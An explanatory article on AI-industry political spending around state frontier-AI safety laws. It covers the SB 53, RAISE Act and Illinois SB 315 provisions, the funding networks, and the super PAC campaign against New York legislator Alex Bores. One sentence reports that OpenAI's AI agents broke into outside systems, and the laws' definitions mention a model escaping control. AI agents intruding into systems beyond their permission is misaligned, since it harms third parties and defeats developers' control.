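# Political spending by AI companies and investors against state legislators who sponsor AI safety bills

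## State AI safety bills and the rules on political spending

Since August 2025, AI companies, their executives and their investors have become major donors in American politics. By late September 2026 they had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups attack, or threaten to attack, state legislators who write laws on the safety of advanced AI. The best-documented target is Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who sponsored one of those laws, ran for Congress and lost his primary in June 2026. Others, including the AI company Anthropic, have funded the opposing side. It is not yet known whether such spending, or the fear of it, changes what state officials propose, support or sign.

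An AI safety bill would require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans, report incidents or limit dangerous releases. Its sponsor is the legislator who introduces it and leads the effort to pass it. State legislatures also debate separate bills on chatbots for children and on software that screens job applicants, but the politics of those bills are different.

### Why states write the rules

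By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, known in the industry as frontier models. State legislators took up the issue instead. Legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in June.

A state law on frontier models can have effects well beyond that state. A company that sells one model nationwide has little reason to build a second one for California, so it will tend to follow the California rule everywhere. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, made this point about the first major state bill, which would have set a de facto national standard without a federal one. This is why donors with national interests care about individual members of the New York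 Assembly or the Illinois Senate.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois law

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. They would also have needed the ability to switch those models off (*Los Angeles Times*, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models.

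Wiener followed SB 1047 with a milder bill, SB 53. In July 2025 he amended it to require more transparency from frontier developers and strengthen protections for whistleblowers. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the new focus on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047, and noted that the new generation of state bills had dropped liability for developers. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 also singles out models by size, so the objection in his veto message probably does not explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The removal of the liability provisions is a more plausible reason. SB 53 already left out those provisions in July 2025, a month before the AI industry's large political groups appeared, so spending by those groups cannot explain the omission.

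SB 53 is designed for regulating with limited evidence, when writing rules too early may entrench bad policy but waiting too long may leave the public exposed. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law (Singer et al., 2026), companies design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies gain powers to check the companies' claims.

Bores introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in the Assembly, and the legislature passed it on June 12, 2025 (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2025). That version was stronger than the final law and would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The signed text did not yet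 contain those amendments, because New York's legislature passes such chapter amendments afterwards as a separate bill (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois State Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as a sign of an emerging consensus.

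The three enacted laws share most of their text. Each applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) estimates that only a few companies currently qualify. A large developer must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with biological or other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Developers must also publish a report on each new model they release and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

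These laws do not require developers to get a license or a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Gluck's updated *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) finds that neither law prescribes a specific test. A developer writes its own plan, and the attorney general can sue if the developer fails to follow it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of all three states, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The institute, a think tank generally friendly to business, seems unlikely to have judged SB 1047 as favorably.

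Apart from the audits, the remaining differences are mostly differences of degree. They are drawn from Gluck, KPMG and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |
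| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

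### Federal attempts to override the states

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so within the powers a statute gives it. A president's order binds federal agencies but cannot by itself cancel a state law.

According to *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), Congress had tried and failed twice by the spring of 2026 to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A later attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed. President Donald Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part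 of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House released a framework asking Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard.

The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both went to court over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by automated decision systems. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, and no court has settled the question.

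The federal campaign against state AI laws has had some effect despite its weak legal basis. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center credits it with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, though it did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Federal pressure, rather than campaign money, may therefore explain why a state bill was weakened, since a governor may fear a lawsuit or the loss of federal funds more than a television ad.

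The debate in Congress has moved from whether to have national rules to which state laws those rules should leave in force. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed "reverse federalism," its term for writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempting the states. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) discusses that proposal alongside a bipartisan draft from the same week, the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and leading members of both parties sharply criticized it.

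Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. In exchange, states could place no new substantive obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of a state AI safety law. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

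*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. On November 19 Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. *Broadband Breakfast* reports that the leading bill is already changing in that direction, ahead of Democrats taking control of the House in January 2027. As of the start of December 2026, Congress had not preempted the state laws.

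The usual case for preemption is that fifty sets of rules cost too much to follow. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a regulatory patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating. That may be right for AI in general, but it is less convincing for frontier safety, because lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine find the three state laws so alike that together they already work as a national standard. The three laws also let developers use an equivalent federal standard if one appears, although Illinois would accept only a standard with audits at least as rigorous as its own. OpenAI's proposal suggests another reason to fight over state bills, which is that their text may become the first draft of the federal law.

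### The legal channels for political money

American law sorts political money largely by how close the spender stands to the candidate. The closer the spender, the tighter the limits.

A direct contribution is a gift to a candidate's own campaign. In federal races in 2025 and 2026, an individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so even a billionaire investor may give at most $7,000 to a House candidate who runs in both. A company may not give its own funds to a federal candidate, but it may sponsor a traditional political action committee, or PAC. The PAC collects voluntary, capped donations, mainly from executives and shareholders, and can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election.

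There is no limit on independent expenditures, which openly support or oppose a candidate but are not coordinated with any candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed limits on contributions, because a large gift can buy favors, but struck down limits on independent spending, which it treated as protected speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court extended that protection to corporations and unions by five votes to four, allowing them to spend unlimited sums from their treasuries on independent expenditures. It reasoned that spending without coordination does not give rise to corruption. The ruling did not change the ban on corporate gifts to federal candidates, and eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules in the case.

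A federal appeals court ruled that same year, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, that the government may not cap donations to groups that only spend independently. The court reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, donations to fund it do not either. The ruling led to the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. One donor can supply its whole budget. A federal super PAC must report its spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year.

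The Campaign Legal Center, which wants this whole framework overturned, argues that a super PAC's presence or absence can decide who is able to mount a serious campaign, and later how the winner votes. The justices in *Citizens United* were thinking of a candidate who owes a spender a favor, but a legislator who drops a bill to avoid becoming a target owes no one a favor, and no rule on coordination covers that case.

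The ban on coordination keeps independent expenditures legally distinct from contributions. If a super PAC runs an ad at a candidate's request, or after substantial discussion with the campaign about its plans, the law can treat the cost as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. The FEC looks at who paid for the ad, what it contains and how the spender dealt with the campaign, and it finds a violation only if the facts meet all three parts of this test. A campaign may still post its preferred messages on a public website, where any super PAC can read them. Super PACs may also plan with each other as closely as they like, provided they don't involve candidates or parties, so a network of linked committees can divide up the work.

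Unlike super PACs, dark money groups mostly do not disclose their donors. A typical dark money group is a non-profit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which may spend on elections as long as politics is not its primary activity. It can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the non-profit as the donor but does not name the non-profit's funders.

Issue advertising concerns a bill or policy and does not ask people to vote for or against anyone. An ad can name a legislator, condemn the legislator's bill and give an office telephone number without meeting the definition of an independent expenditure. Even so, federal law requires a group that spends more than $10,000 on broadcast, cable or satellite ads naming a federal candidate to disclose the spending if the ads reach that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. This requirement does not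 cover online ads.

Lobbying is older than all of these and does not depend on an election. Companies pay people to argue their case to legislators, governors and their staff, as the technology industry did against SB 1047. Federal and state laws require lobbyists to register and report, but do not cap what a client may spend. A company can pay for lobbying on a bill while its executives fund a super PAC that opposes the bill's sponsor. These payments may go undisclosed, and any that are disclosed will appear in separate public records.

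The rules on election spending depend on the office a candidate is seeking, even if the candidate already holds a different one. Bores was a state legislator running for Congress, so federal limits and FEC reporting rules governed the money in his race. New York's rules would have applied if he had run for another term in the Assembly. Under *Citizens United*, no state can ban independent spending by corporations. Their other rules vary. California lets companies give directly to legislative candidates, up to the same cap as individuals. New York limits a company's contributions to a total of $5,000 a year. Illinois lifts its contribution limits for every candidate in a legislative race once an individual or an independent committee has spent more than $100,000 on it, so a bill's sponsor who is under attack can accept larger contributions.

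## Who pays, and through which organisations

Four sources account for most of the known money. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Meta committed $65 million, and Anthropic gave $40 million. The total is $180 million, close to the Campaign Legal Center's figure for the whole industry.

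The investors and the Brockmans both fund Leading the Future, a network that supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Meta runs its own committees, which focus mainly on state elections. Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First, a network formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it.

### Leading the Future and its arms

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a $100 million effort. In its press release, it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and to oppose the people who support them. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act two months earlier, and California's was considering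 SB 53. The network's first targets therefore included the two states furthest along in regulating frontier models.

Its two leaders come from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods the new group set out to copy. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee.

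Leading the Future is a super PAC that passes most of its money to two others, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican ones. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) found in federal filings that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November 2026, including $20 million to each arm. Koltai also compared two of the resulting ads, neither of which mentioned AI. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". An ad has to name the committee that paid for it, so having two arms means that neither party's voters see the name of the committee helping the other side.

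One smaller branch is Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) dark money group. Another is American Mission Florida, a state-level committee that received $3 million from Leading the Future in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. A further super PAC, Building the Future, appeared later in the year to support data center construction.

The network's fundraising total is harder to establish, because the totals it announced are far above those in its filings. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and by April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million together with its affiliates. Its filings for 2025 show $50.1 million, according to Axios' guide *The AI influence network's power players* (February 2026). The super PAC took in another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war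 could reshape Congress* (2026) put the sum at just over $75 million, which matches those two amounts combined. Koltai attributes the full $125 million to federal filings, but this seems to be the group's own number.

The group may have included promised money in its higher figures, since it had received only half of the $50 million gift it announced from the Brockmans. Some of the money may also have gone to Build American AI, where the public cannot see it. Outsiders can verify only $75 million. The higher figures come from the group itself, which benefits from appearing well funded.

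Nearly all of that $75 million came from two sets of donors. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and the Brockmans gave $25 million. The network also names as supporters Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; Ron Conway, an early investor in many technology companies; and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Given these totals, they can have given only small amounts to the super PAC, though they may have given more to its non-profit.

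That left the network vulnerable when its donors lost enthusiasm. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), an article in Transformer, a newsletter openly critical of the group, reports that Leading the Future disclosed no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. It also reports that Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said Conway regretted having given. The network finished the election with just over $20 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), which is still a large sum with which to threaten state legislators in 2027.

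### OpenAI and its president

OpenAI denies that Leading the Future is its super PAC, as news reports often describe it. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, the company wrote that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that it had no PAC funded by employees, and that the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity. It added that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group represents its views.

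The available figures support OpenAI's statement about its spending. The Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI among the companies and individuals behind its $180 million total, but the gifts listed at the start of this section already account for that total, so the Center may be counting Brockman's money as the company's. OpenAI did not mention gifts to non-profits in its statement, so the statement does not rule them out.

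OpenAI says it has no influence over Leading the Future, but Hashim and Irwin write that Chris Lehane, who oversees the company's political work as its head of global affairs, helped found the group. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had also both supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025.

OpenAI's public position has since changed considerably. In September 2026, after some of its own AI agents had broken into outside systems, the company asked for mandatory national safety rules. It also endorsed four California AI bills, including some it had earlier declined to back, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, pointed out that Brockman had signed a White House safety agreement on the company's behalf while the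 group he had helped to fund was spending millions on candidates who oppose restrictions on AI.

OpenAI's employees had questioned Lehane about Leading the Future well before that, at a meeting in May (Inc. (2026)). On June 1 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed them the company's statement in advance (Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). Ten days later Brockman told staff in a message that the super PAC had become a distraction for them and that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only on September 30, when The New York Times published the message. In July a group of employees had given more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC founded by Democratic organizers (Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*).

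Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's change of mind. That is probably partly right, since Brockman's own message was about the effect on staff, but other factors may have contributed. Leading the Future had told the Times to expect the second $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, so the money was already overdue by the May meeting. Brockman also said in May that the couple disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

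### Meta's committees

Meta gives as a company rather than through an executive, and it has concentrated on the states. Its largest committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, received $45 million to fight state AI bills that Meta considers onerous. A second committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, launched in 2025 and supports candidates for California state office from either party. The two committees account for the $65 million, which implies about $20 million for the California committee.

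The American Technology Excellence Project has two offshoots. Forge the Future supports Republicans and began in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats and began in Illinois. Brian Baker, a Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, help run the operation. Axios attributes the whole $65 million to these two offshoots, on top of the $45 million for their parent, which would put Meta's spending at $110 million before counting California. A total of $65 million is more likely, because the parts add up to it and it fits the Campaign Legal Center's total.

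When it launched the California committee, Meta said that the state's "regulatory environment could stifle innovation, block AI progress", and damage its lead in technology. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* reported that legislators there had introduced more than 50 AI-related bills that year. The committee's platform also includes leaving decisions about children's online safety to parents. Because Meta runs social networks, it has a great deal at stake in laws on children and chatbots, so its spending cannot be counted simply as money against AI safety bills. A legislator who sponsors both kinds of bill would have trouble telling which one had drawn Meta's attention.

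Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, may matter after 2026. It plans to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose.

### The donors' case, and the reply

The donors argue that the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, although only that state's voters chose the legislators who wrote it. If several states pass such laws with different definitions and deadlines, a developer must satisfy all of them before it releases anything. A company the size of Meta can hire the lawyers to do this, but a startup may not be able to. The donors also argue that regulators in fifty states would duplicate work that requires scarce technical expertise.

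The donors add that delay is dangerous as well as expensive, because American companies are competing with Chinese ones. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned at the launch that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with economic strength and national security. Vlasto and Moffatt said they were responding to a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and build "a patchwork of regulation". In their view, Congress should write the rules for AI because it answers to the whole country and can weigh safety against security and trade. Vlasto told CNBC that the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" soon, while the technology is still young (CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026)).

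This is a good argument for passing a federal law but, as critics point out, a much weaker one for removing state laws before a federal law exists. The moratorium that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported in 2025 would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years without setting national safety rules. Hashim and Irwin say that Leading the Future went on to support preemption without an equivalent federal standard, and they call that position untenable with voters. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, told CNBC that members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing". Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

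The critics' reply was strongest in 2025 and early 2026. From the summer, the donors could point to federal proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on transparency and audits. But none of these had become law by December, and a state that repealed its own rules before then would have had no federal ones to replace them.

Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes state laws as such, and cites its support for New York's RAISE Act. The group supports the act as Governor Hochul amended it, with weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties, and it spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a tougher version. The amendments also brought the act close to California's law, so the group's support for it doesn't show whether the group wants uniform rules or simply weaker ones.

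A strict federal law should appeal to donors who worry about complying with fifty state rulebooks, but not to those who worry about being regulated. Leading the Future has not had to take a position on such a law when it was close to passing, though its stated opposition to rules that "unduly constrain" AI suggests that it would want a light federal standard. Its opponents do not reject preemption in principle. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that if Washington found a "comprehensive federal approach", overriding the states would be natural. The two networks disagree mostly about how demanding the national rule should be and whether state laws should stay in force until there is one.

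### Public First

Public First reverses the structure of Leading the Future. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) dark money group, sits above three super PACs. Its leaders, Carson (an Oklahoma Democrat) and Chris Stewart (a Utah Republican), are both former members of Congress. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties and mostly passes its money on to the other two.

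The network aims to counter the industry's spending with its own. When it announced on June 30, 2026, that it had raised more than $80 million, Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". A quarter of that money had come in during the previous ten days, around the time of Bores's primary, and the organizers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). If they are right, the attacks on Bores helped the network raise money to defend other sponsors.

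Public First's ads resemble its rival's. Koltai found that the group's two party arms also praised or criticized President Trump depending on the audience, and that their ads likewise left out AI. Voters in a given district would have struggled to tell from the ads alone that the two networks were fighting over AI regulation.

### Whether Anthropic's money reaches elections

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. *Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action* (February 2026), the company's announcement, said the gift would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. It mentioned no limits on how the group could use the money, and it did not say the money would go to candidates, as early reports did. Reuters wrote that Anthropic would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates", and a Bloomberg story was headlined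 *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* quoted a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had restricted the gift "from being used to influence federal elections". Anthropic disclosed this only after the newsletter asked whether the donation complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. The company may therefore have imposed the restriction because of that law, as well as from any wish to stay out of campaigns. *Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action* (July 2026) described the restriction more broadly, saying that neither gift may be used to influence a candidate's election at any level of government.

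The known transfers are consistent with Anthropic's account. By early November Public First Action had moved $24.3 million to its three super PACs, according to the filings that Koltai examined. The non-profit had raised at least $60 million from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June, more than enough to cover those transfers. Outsiders cannot confirm how each donor's money was used, because a 501(c)(4) does not publish that information. But the early reports were wrong, or at least claimed more than the evidence showed.

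Even so, a restricted gift can help a group spend on elections. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's educational work, the group can keep its other donations for its super PACs. Spending the gift also raises the group's limit on political activity under the tax rules, which people in the field usually read as just under half of a 501(c)(4)'s total spending. Each dollar spent on education therefore allows almost a dollar of election spending from other donors' gifts, so Anthropic's $40 million, once spent, would allow nearly $40 million.

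Education and electioneering are also hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an ad campaign telling viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Because the ad does not tell anyone how to vote, it can count as issue advertising, which Anthropic's condition seems to allow. A similar ad could praise a state legislator for sponsoring a safety bill.

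Transformer argued that the confusion helped Public First, because politicians had some political protection for supporting regulation as long as they believed a very rich company was behind the network's campaign spending. The network got that benefit without having to spend the money. The same reasoning applies to the $140 million that Leading the Future has claimed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC in the second quarter of 2026. The committee raised about $3.4 million that quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and staff, and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily to support Bores (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*). Some of Amodei's gift very likely reached that race. Brockman's $25 million was also a personal donation, so anyone who attributes it to OpenAI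 should attribute Amodei's $1 million to Anthropic.

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has also set up a traditional PAC. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the company registered it in April as AnthroPAC. Employees may each give it up to $5,000 a year, and it plans to support candidates of both parties.

The table below lists the main organisations. Transfers between committees appear under both giver and receiver, so adding the amounts together would count those transfers twice. The figures for the party arms come from Koltai, and most of the others come from Axios.

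| Organization | Known funders | Amount and date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (super PAC) | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million; small sums from others | Over $75 million in filings (June 2026); over $140 million claimed with affiliates (April 2026) | Elect candidates who favor light rules and one national framework |
| Think Big (super PAC) | Leading the Future | $20 million (November 2026) | Its Democratic arm |
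| American Mission (super PAC) | Leading the Future | $20 million (November 2026) | Its Republican arm |
| Build American AI (non-profit) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed (February 2026) | Its advocacy arm |
| American Technology Excellence Project (super PAC) | Meta | $45 million (February 2026) | Oppose state AI bills, through both parties |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | Meta | About $20 million (February 2026) | Support friendly candidates for California state office |
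| Public First Action (non-profit) | Anthropic, $40 million; the rest mostly undisclosed | Over $80 million (June 30, 2026), then $20 million from Anthropic (July 21, 2026) | Promote AI safeguards and defend state laws |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (super PAC) | Public First Action and Public First PAC | $19.4 million (November 2026) | Support Democrats who favor safeguards |
| Defending Our Values PAC (super PAC) | Public First Action and Public First PAC | $8.2 million (November 2026) | Support Republicans who favor safeguards |
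| Guardrails Alliance (super PAC) | Technology workers, including OpenAI staff | $1.65 million in new donations (October 2026) | Oppose candidates backed by Leading the Future |

### Anthropic's interest in its own regulation

The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among a very small group of companies, executives and investors who profit from AI and are paying to shape the rules for it. Anthropic is worth close to $1 trillion and, like OpenAI, is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has a great deal to gain from regulation that suits it.

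The policies Anthropic supports could give it an advantage over competitors. If it already tests its models and publishes the results, a law requiring this would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that does neither. Anthropic also asks for tighter controls on exports of AI chips and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both measures would hold back the Chinese companies that sell cheaper alternatives to its products.

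Anthropic replied to this objection in its February announcement. It wrote that the policies are not for its benefit as a developer, because effective regulation "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said transparency rules should cover only the companies building the most powerful models, to avoid burdening smaller firms. In July it went further and asked for independent evaluation, civil penalties and, ultimately, a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

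The exemption for small firms is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to shut out startups, but it doesn't address the advantage over large rivals or the export controls. The July proposals are better evidence of sincerity, since a power to block releases could be used against Anthropic's own models and seriously harm the company. Anthropic may expect its own models to be cleared and its rivals' models to be blocked, but a company that wanted only a modest advantage could have stopped at the transparency laws that California and New York had already passed.

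Public First's campaign has as its first demand that AI companies be more transparent, but the group discloses less about its own funding than Leading the Future does. The donors behind Leading the Future's $75 million are public, though Build American AI's are not. At Public First, the organization at the top is the one that does not disclose its donors. Carson has said that they include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, but Anthropic is the only large donor publicly known, and only because it announced its gifts. At least $60 million came from people or organizations whose names the group does not have to publish.

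## The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to companies and governments, and then at several startups. In 2022 he ran for the New York State Assembly, arguing that "one person in Albany should know how tech works", and won the primary by fewer than 500 votes. In *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, published in Politico Magazine, Scola (2026) describes a legislator who hoped to work with the AI industry. Bores discussed drafts of the RAISE Act with people at AI companies and, over several rounds of revision, dropped some of the provisions they disliked most, including outside audits. A startup founder close to him recalls warning him that these people were not his friends.

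In September 2025 Jerry Nadler, the longtime Democratic representative for New York's 12th congressional district, announced his retirement. The district, in the middle of Manhattan, is among the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country, so the winner of the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, was almost certain to win the seat. Bores filed his *Statement of Candidacy* (2025) with the FEC on October 20. His launch video opened with footage from a baby monitor, and he said his three-month-old son was a large part of why he was running, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill, Mounts Run* (2025).

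### Leading the Future picks its first target

On November 17, four weeks after Bores filed, Leading the Future announced that he would be the first candidate it tried to defeat. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the United States in AI, CNBC reported in *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). They also called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China. At the time, Governor Hochul had not signed the act and could still negotiate changes to it. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, an Associated Press story by Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), quotes Bores's later statement that the donors had pledged $10 million to stop him.

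The race had other attractions for the group. Manhattan is full of journalists, so a defeat there would get national attention. The field was also crowded. A person familiar with AI political spending described the opportunity to Scola: "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory." With that many candidates, Bores would probably lose whatever the group did.

Leading the Future could punish Bores for being the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, but it had little prospect of replacing him with a candidate who opposed laws like it. Micah Lasher, who became his main rival, was also a member of the Assembly and had co-sponsored the act.

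### The December ad on the RAISE Act

Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, released its first ad against Bores in December 2025. Over ominous music, Think Big argued that the RAISE Act would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules", crush innovation, cost New York jobs and fail to keep people safe. The ad showed Bores's face looming over the state capitol, then a New York Times story about a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores had co-hosted and that "proponents of effective altruism" had attended. Effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and some see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The ad next showed Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and convicted fraudster who had been a major funder of the movement.

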